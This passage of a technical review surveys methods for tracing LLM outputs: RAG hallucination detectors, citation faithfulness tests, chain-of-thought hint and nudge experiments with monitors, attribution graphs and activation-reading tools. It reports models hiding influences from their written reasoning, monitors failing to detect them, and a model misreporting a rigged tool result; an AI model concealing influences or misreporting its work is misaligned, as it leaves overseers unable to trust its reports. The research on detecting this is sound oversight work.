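Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt. Their developers mostly want to catch hallucinations, which here means claims that the documents contradict or don't support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, try to detect these by measuring how much the model uses the documents and how much it uses its memory.

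They rely on the different roles of two components in each transformer layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token position separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The **external context score** measures the use of the documents. For each attention head, ReDeEP selects the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors to get $e$. It then computes the cosine similarity between $e$ and the final-layer vector $x_n$ at the current position in the response:

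$$E = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n \rVert}$$

A high score means that the output is similar in meaning to the text the head attended to.

The **parametric knowledge score** measures what a feed-forward network adds. ReDeEP takes the residual stream before and after the network and converts each vector into probabilities for the next token. It does this with the "logit lens", which applies the model's final decoding step to a vector from an earlier layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of difference that is 0 when they are identical:

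$$P = \text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{before}}),\, q(x^{\text{after}})\big)$$

The hallucination score adds up $P$ over a set $F$ of feed-forward networks in later layers and subtracts the sum of $E$ over a set $A$ of "copying heads", which tend to carry tokens forward from earlier text:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{F} P - \beta \sum_{A} E$$

ReDeEP averages this over all tokens in the response. A second version compares whole chunks of text.

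As expected, 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones, and feed-forward networks in later layers had higher memory scores in the hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the selected feed-forward networks. These changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model, so these components seem to influence whether a response is truthful.

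That doesn't establish that the scores measure the source of an answer. Suppose a contract gives a notice period of 45 days, and the model has learned that 30 is typical. If a feed-forward network changes the probabilities from 0.9 for "45" and 0.1 for "30" to 0.2 and 0.8, $P$ is about 0.28. It would be the same if the network made the reverse change, towards the contract. $P$ measures how much the network changed the prediction, but not whether the change came from memory. Similarly, $E$ can be high when the model recalls a fact that also appears in the document.

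In a related criticism, *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) points out that the ReDeEP study linked its scores to hallucination without checking that they reflect the use of context or memory. *LUMINA*'s context score measures the effect of changing the evidence, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities given the retrieved documents with those given random documents. Its memory score is higher when the model's final prediction emerges only in later layers. As predicted, the context score was higher on average with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. These checks support the averages, but many individual scores could still be wrong. The memory score also depends on the logit lens, which *FACTUM* (2026) calls an unreliable proxy for the state of the residual stream.

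### A shortcut in the benchmark

Most of these detectors have been tested on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the hallucinations. The two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75 on responses from Llama-2-7B, and both had an AUROC of 0.82 on responses from Llama-2-13B.

However, hallucinations are much more common in one of RAGTruth's three tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose (data-to-text), compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, therefore tested a rule that flags all data-to-text responses and only those. Its AUROC was 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's, even though the rule doesn't use the content of the responses. The table gives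 their results for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The rule scores exactly 0.50 within each task because it treats every response in a task the same. ReDeEP did only somewhat better than 0.50 on questions and summaries, and worse on data-to-text. An ordinary linear probe did better on every task, but the mix of tasks also raises its overall score. A probe can identify the data-to-text task perfectly from Llama-2-7B's activations, perhaps just by detecting the format of the data.

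These detectors also transfer badly to other datasets. With settings chosen on RAGTruth, ReDeEP scored 0.50 on Dolly, another collection of responses based on documents. Linear probes trained on RAGTruth scored about 0.51 on SQuAD. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler measure, the share of attention that goes to earlier text. It separated hallucinated from faithful output on a set of news summaries but not on a second dataset.

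Longer documents cause further problems. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose documents average about 9,300 characters. ReDeEP's F1 score for finding hallucinations fell from 0.61–0.63 on RAGTruth to about 0.53 on TRIVIA+. Flagging every response would score about 0.52, because 35% of the responses in TRIVIA+ contain hallucinations. ReDeEP also could not process 14–22% of the responses because the documents were too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the documents and the response and gave a verdict, scored 0.69.

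### Later detectors

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to combine ReDeEP's scores. They computed the context score for all 448 attention heads of Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, and the memory score for its 28 layers. They found no link between the context score and copying heads in this model, so they could not select heads as ReDeEP does. Instead, they removed redundant scores and trained the classifier on the remaining 341.

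The test of the small classifier used questions about company financial reports, not RAGTruth. The classifier had an F1 score of 74.7% on Qwen3-0.6b's own responses and 75.4% on responses from GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5, judging the same responses, scored 84.4% and 76.9%. The classifier found 94% of GPT-4.1-mini's hallucinated responses, but 37% of the responses it flagged contained no hallucination. Other AI systems supplied the labels, so these figures partly measure agreement with those systems.

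The result on GPT-4.1-mini is useful to a developer who can't access that model's activations. However, Qwen3-0.6b's activations can show only how Qwen3-0.6b processes the document and response, not where GPT-4.1-mini got its answer. If GPT-4.1-mini recalled a figure that the document also contains, the classifier should ideally accept it. In the terms introduced earlier, this is corroborative attribution, even though the method was meant to measure what the model used.

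*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) differs more from ReDeEP. Like AttriWiki, its training data excludes one of the two sources. The questions cover facts on Wikipedia whose references date from after May 23, 2024, too late for the four models that wrote the responses to have learned them. About half the prompts include the passage with the answer. The rest include only similar passages, and the model should decline to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens in the responses.

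They then attached a small neural network to the model's middle layer and trained both together, which changes the model itself. The training objective adds a penalty for poor next-token predictions to a penalty for failing to identify hallucinated tokens. In Llama-2-7B, hallucinated and supported tokens became easier to separate (AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90), and the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. In Qwen3-4B, which hallucinated much less to begin with, the share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

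RAGognizer scored an AUROC of 0.87 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which was not in its training data. ReDeEP scored 0.60–0.65 on the same part for the three Llama models that Dubanowska and colleagues tested. RAGognizer is probably the better detector, but the comparison isn't exact, because ReDeEP examined each model's own responses while RAGognizer used Qwen3-4B to examine responses that other models had written. LettuceDetect, which reads only text and was trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.92.

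Ridder and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.96 when the document agreed with the model's memory, 0.94 when the two conflicted and 0.69 when there was no document. The drop without a document suggests that the detector mostly learned to check responses against one. MiniCheck-7B, a text-only checker, had almost the same results, with AUROCs of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.68.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph that shows which pieces of text contributed to each part of a response. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score for a generated token among the inputs that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer back to the prompt, keeping the total constant. The researchers split the documents and the response into fragments, mostly sentences. They combine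 the token scores within each fragment, ignoring words that carry little meaning, and draw an edge from each important source fragment to the response fragment it influenced.

Hallucinated fragments tended to depend more on earlier parts of the response and less on the documents. This isn't a reliable sign on its own, since a correct statement of someone's age can depend mainly on a birth year earlier in the response. So the method uses the internal measurements to select each fragment's sources, and a small language model reads the fragment together with those sources and judges whether it is a hallucination.

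On RAGTruth, the graph method achieved F1 scores of 76.6% for Llama-7B and 81.8% for Llama-13B. These scores can't be compared with ReDeEP's, because Hu and colleagues appear to calculate F1 for finding correct responses, not hallucinated ones. By that measure, labelling every response correct would score about 65% and 75% on data with this mix of correct and hallucinated responses. The method therefore adds information, but less than its F1 scores alone would suggest. It is also slow, because it computes gradients through the model for every generated token.

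### Beyond factual recall

None of these experiments tested whether a detector can recognize the output of a model that has been steered or has a known bias or fixation. Sun and colleagues altered activations to study the causes of hallucination and to reduce it, but they didn't test whether ReDeEP could detect the change. Good results on recalled names and retrieved documents don't show that the same probes would work on such models.

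There are reasons to doubt it. The AttriWiki probe has two labels, "prompt" and "memory", and an injected feature is neither. If someone adds a steering vector $\alpha v$ to activations $h$ that a linear probe reads, the direct effect on the probe is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b + \alpha\, w \cdot v)$$

The change in the probe's output depends on the angle between $v$ and the probe's direction $w$. Suppose $w \cdot h + b$ is −2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.12 that the answer came from memory. If $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ is 3, the probability rises to 0.73, and if it is −3, it falls to below 0.01. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's output doesn't change. The vector also affects later layers, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A later section covers a different tool, a probe trained to find injected directions.

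Even a correct label may not reveal that a model has a fixation. When Golden Gate Claude wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge, "memory" would have been a reasonable label for much of the story. But it would be just as reasonable for an ordinary love story, because in both cases the user supplied no text to copy.

A learned bias poses a similar problem. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question about an X-ray, which is neither a name copied from a passage nor a fact recalled about the patient. AttriWiki's training examples all end in names, and Brink and colleagues say the method struggles when an answer has no clear name to examine. The version that reads the first generated token could still label "Yes", but nobody could interpret the label without first testing the probe on such answers.

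A useful test would be to steer a model towards a name that neither the passage nor the model's memory gives as the answer, and record how the probe labels the model's output. If the label were usually "memory", the probe could at least be used to flag that the answer had not come from the passage. If it were often "prompt", the probe would falsely reassure someone looking for tampering.

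## Checking citations and written reasoning

Most people who use a language model can't read its activations or rerun a prompt dozens of times, but they can read the model's own account of where its answer came from. This account can include citations, which name the passages that are supposed to support its claims, and a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Because the model generates both, they can also be driven by its internal state and not by the evidence.

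### Citations that support a claim without causing it

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited page supports the claim, and faithful only if the page also helped lead the model to make that claim. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization.

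The text is identical either way, so *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that testing for faithfulness requires looking inside the model. That is true of a single answer, but a tester can also learn something by editing the passages and asking again. Wallat and colleagues did this in 2024 and reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B:

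1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The tester copies four words from one of those sentences onto the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

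Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same prompt without the planted words, a control that the 2024 study lacked. This control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. The model cited such passages 79–90% of the time after planting, but this doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations, because it had cited all of them before. In the main version of the test, which measured whether the sentence's citation moved to a new passage, 9–15% of citations moved on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 2.9% moved on a set about web pages.

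If the citation moves, matching words can determine what a model cites, but the answer didn't necessarily come from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and still chosen the citation by its wording.

The researchers also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None had clearly more faithful citations than the original, and one did slightly worse. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. But we have little reason to expect one, because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

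### Facts from memory with citations attached

*Cited but Unused* tests more directly where a claim came from. The researchers change a number, usually a date, throughout the passages and count a claim as coming from memory if the model still gives the original number. The share of claims from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest one they tested (14 billion parameters) and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in telling the two apart.

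The rates depend on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was 2–5 years off, 8.2% at 18–40 years and 16.3% at 120–200 years. The model may well have used the original passage and rejected the altered one only because its date was absurd. An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unedited, which roughly doubled the rates because a model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

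The researchers then tried four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. None did better than chance at finding the claims made from memory. The edit had removed the remembered number from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted these claims, and the programs seem to be bad at noticing a changed number. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it remembers. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result because no passage still contained the remembered number.

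The best detectors compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. They had an average AUROC of 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory. One reason is that the comparison, like other deletion tests, measures what the model knows and not what it used. For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

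### The hint test

Researchers test chains of thought in a similar way. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. The model's faithfulness score is the share of switches that pass this check.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change a model's answer without the model mentioning the bias in its explanation, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models that reason at length before answering mention the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as one claiming that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hints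 was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found in 2026 that this test still works. All thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sometimes followed hints to wrong answers. Anthropic had reported that the test no longer worked on several later models because they had largely stopped following hints. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most effective wrong hint was code that seemed to leak the grader's answer, while a user's stated opinion had almost no effect. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

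All thirty models were more faithful about wrong hints than about correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artifact, because a model sometimes switches to the correct answer without needing the hint. When Redwood removed questions that a model could get right on another try, the median gap fell to 19 points. Many of the newer models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so the original reasoning could mention a hint that is missing from the summary.

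The scores also depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's numbers for DeepSeek-R1, and found that Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did. In *Lie to Me*, two grading methods gave overall scores of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. At the least, scores from different studies aren't comparable.

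*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happened in the model. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defense of the models, but when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, someone looking for a hidden influence still can't conclude that the hint had no effect.

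Hints are even less likely to appear in the reasoning when they arrive through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same text about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to have written that they were tailoring it if the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 were also less likely to write this when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Each question had only two sides, so some answers probably matched by coincidence, which would lower the rates at which models mentioned tailoring.

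### Casual remarks and instructions to hide

Many tests of chain-of-thought monitoring tell the model to hide something and then check whether a second model can find it in the reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, argue that these tests overstate how well monitoring works. They compared two ways of giving a model the same irrelevant detail, which they call a nudge. In the implicit version, the prompt mentions the detail in passing, for example that people have criticized an airline's labor practices. In the explicit version, the prompt tells the model to act on the detail and conceal that it did.

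They tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task:

- **Everyday choices** between two options, such as which flight to book.
- **Ratings** of essays, job applicants, medical cases and creative writing. One nudge was a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde.
- **Hard exam questions**, preceded by worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position.
- **Coding tasks** in which the model could choose the software library.

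For each task, they first established what the model did without the nudge. They then measured how often a monitor based on GPT-5 detected the nudge's influence in the reasoning, counting only cases where the nudge changed the outcome. They told the monitor exactly which nudge to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know. The monitor agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time on a sample of 120 cases.

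| Task | Passing remark | Remark, with developer's guidance | Instruction to hide | Instruction to hide, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 5% | 62% | 52% |
| Ratings | 57% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| Exam questions | 5% (Grok 3 Mini: 75%) | not tested | 60% | 49% |
| Coding | 93% | 57% | 94% | 69% |

In the exam row, the "passing remark" is the pattern in the examples, and the 5% is an average over the other six models.

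Telling a model to hide an influence often made it easier to detect, because the model tended to mention the instruction in its reasoning. The passing remarks also reversed 31–53% of the everyday choices, depending on the model, but the monitor found their influence in only 16% of those cases. Coding was the exception, with detection above 90% in both versions.

The developer's guidance is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. For everyday choices, it told the model to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience, and not on details that the user mentioned in passing. Detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks changed almost as many choices as before. The instruction mainly removed the remarks from the model's written reasoning. A developer who added such a prompt and then read the reasoning could easily conclude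 that it had fixed the bias.

Much of the drop in detection under added prompts came from cases where the model discussed the nudge in its written reasoning and explicitly dismissed it, even though the nudge had measurably shifted the ratings.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland note several limits. Their monitor is itself a language model, and a better one, perhaps with access to activations, might detect more. The Claude models returned only summaries of their reasoning. The results are averages over the nudges chosen for the study, so they don't show how bad the worst cases are. The models also had no hidden aims, so the results may not apply to a model that acquired such aims in training.

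### Steering while the model reasons

In a smaller experiment, Duzan and Cooper Stickland steered Qwen3-8B during the coding tasks to see whether its reasoning would reveal a change in behavior that came from the activations and left no trace in the prompt. For each of six concepts, they averaged the activations for 20 sentences that expressed the concept and subtracted the average for 20 that expressed its opposite. They scaled the resulting vector to length 15 and added it to the residual stream at layer 16 of 36.

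The reported experiment doesn't quite match that aim. Every counted run had a nudge in the prompt, and the monitor, GPT-4o, checked for the nudge, not the steering. So the results show whether steering makes a model less open about an influence visible in the prompt, but not whether its reasoning would reveal the steering itself.

Without steering, the model switched libraries in 20 of 44 runs and revealed the nudge in its reasoning in 18 of those 20 (90%). When steered with a vector for rationalizing decisions in technical terms, it switched in 19 runs and revealed the nudge in 12 of them (63%). With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. A vector for concealment lowered the rate less, to 80%, and one for pragmatism raised it to 100%.

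Surprisingly, the reasoning revealed the nudge in 92–100% of switches when the researchers combined the rationalizing vector with a system prompt giving the kind of guidance that had reduced detection elsewhere. The vector also had no clear effect on everyday choices, where the rate was 34% without it and 38% with it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland call the work an early exploration and note that it covers one small model, one layer and one strength.

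Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) come closer to the original aim in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They steered models along a direction that represents the decision whether to call a tool, which reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often justified the new decision, so a reader of the transcript would see a coherent argument for a choice that the steering had caused. A later section covers a different test, which asks a model directly whether someone has altered its activations.

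### Answers that come before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict the tool decision with a linear probe, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe of this type for yes-or-no questions. The probe uses two averages of the activations at the last token before the reasoning, one for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and one for questions it answers "no". It then measures how closely a new question's activations align with the direction given by the difference between the two averages.

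In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points throughout the chain of thought and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had another language model judge whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate early on, well before the text indicated an answer. For 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 90% confidence or higher throughout. In one example, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods started near chance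 and improved together, so the model seems to have used its written reasoning to reach its answers there.

Some apparent reconsideration is also real. Steps such as backtracking were about half as common in answers with constant high confidence as in the others. In its reasoning on a question about Python, the model first favoured the Python 2 answer, then wrote that the question specified Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

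However, a probe that predicts the answer may only be detecting the next word, not a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the activations just before a model named a wrong option in its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe could identify the option the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to identify than the option about to be named, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

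This objection applies less to Boppana and colleagues' results, because their probe worked from the start of the reasoning and the forced answers mostly matched its predictions. But an early answer can still come from the evidence the model was given. For example, a model could get "45 days" from a contract before it writes any reasoning. Early decoding can show that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer, but it can't identify what did. Attribution graphs, covered in the next section, are meant to do that.

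### Tasks that require written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives the main argument for continuing to read chains of thought. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a full account of the model's thinking. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear there.

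Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with hints that a model has to work out, and in 2026 Arav Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models. A simple hint states the answer. A complex one might number the letters of the alphabet from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. The rate at which models followed a simple hint without mentioning it was above chance for all 11, by up to 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the rate was at most 5 points above chance. When models followed a complex hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

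Dhoot points out that the test can't show whether models ignored the complex hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to use them. Even when models could solve a hint without writing anything, they hid their use of it less than 30% of the time. Dhoot warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models to get past monitors.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland found a smaller benefit. They replaced some of their remarks about everyday choices with chains of facts, so a model had to connect several companies to learn which airline had withheld overtime pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51% of the changed decisions. Most models needed written reasoning once a chain had 6 links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not need it until 15.

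Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the length of task that frontier models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Even when a model does write text before answering, that text may not show its reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), adding meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another, though some models gained little or nothing.

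METR's argument is strongest for influences that take several steps to act on, such as a complicated plan, but a learned bias or an injected feature may need none. Golden Gate Claude needed no intermediate reasoning to bring up the bridge, so there is no reason to expect a chain of thought would have shown where the idea came from.

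## Tracing and translating the model's computation

A probe can only sort answers into the categories its training examples had, such as "prompt" and "memory". Someone with a single suspicious answer and no idea what caused it needs a more open-ended method. They can trace the model's computation backwards from the answer or translate its activations into English.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led from a prompt to one token of the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

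1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. Theirs had 30 million features, of which few are active at once, and many respond to a concept that a person can name.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns into the substitute.
3. Add an "error node" wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's. These nodes correct the totals, but nobody can interpret them.
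4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output token.
5. Remove the features and connections that contributed little, and group the remaining features by meaning.
6. Suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step seems to have been part of the original computation.

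The hint tests described earlier show that a hint changed an answer, and a graph can sometimes show how. In one experiment, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 from the next step, so that the calculation would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the calculation ended at that answer instead. On a similar problem that needed √0.64, the graph showed a genuine calculation, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

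The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention, which the method copies from the original model instead of tracing. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, and other investigators often won't have one.

Graphs can also help to tell a recalled fact from a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline to answer, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed these default features, and the model answered "Basketball". Turning up the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random.

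This mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognized the name without being able to recall a paper. However, turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the effects generally required much stronger activations than occur naturally, so the graph probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

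These examples were also chosen because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph can't explain why a feature stayed inactive, such as one that should have made the model refuse a request. Even when the method works, an experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem this way would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

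### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method whose output anyone can read. They train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat h(z)$, which should match the original. Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

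$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its error, $\mathcal{L}$, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/V$, where $V$ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

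The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model might be processing at each point in a text. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

One experiment tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's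 activations. When this difference was added with enough strength, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but it suggests that the description captured a plan that influenced the output.

The descriptions can also suggest causes that nobody thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed English message about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

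### A tool result that the model replaced

During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and did not mention the discrepancy.

This was in effect a swap test, and it showed that the report was not grounded in the tool's result, but it couldn't show why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that researchers investigating the cause first found active features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

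An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. It showed two competing paths to the answer. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other ran from the user's question through a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active before the model called the tool. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and this second path influenced the output more strongly than the first.

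The translated activations agreed, indicating that the model had computed 491 in advance and referring to deception only after it had given the wrong report. After "491", one description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and in some of these messages the user questioned whether 491 was really the output. Anthropic concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy afterwards and had not planned to deceive anyone. The evidence that the model precomputed the answer is stronger than the evidence that it had no plan to deceive, because the second relies on finding no earlier signs of deception, and both methods can miss such signs.

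The model derived 491 from the question, so 491 was a grounded and correct answer to the problem, but it was an ungrounded and incorrect report of what the tool returned.

In another case from the system card, Opus 4.6 was working on a geometry problem during training. It repeatedly calculated an area of 24 cm² and then incorrectly wrote 48, which training rewarded because of a labelling error. The attribution graph traced this answer to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, and the description of an activation there included the words "the standard answer is 48". The transcript showed that the calculation and the answer disagreed, but the internal evidence pointed to a memorized answer as the cause.

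### Activation oracles

The system card calls its translation tool an activation oracle, although it produced free-form descriptions like those of an autoencoder. The term usually refers to a model that answers specific questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Some asked about the system prompt behind a conversation, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. To show the oracle an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the vector $h$ already there:

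$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

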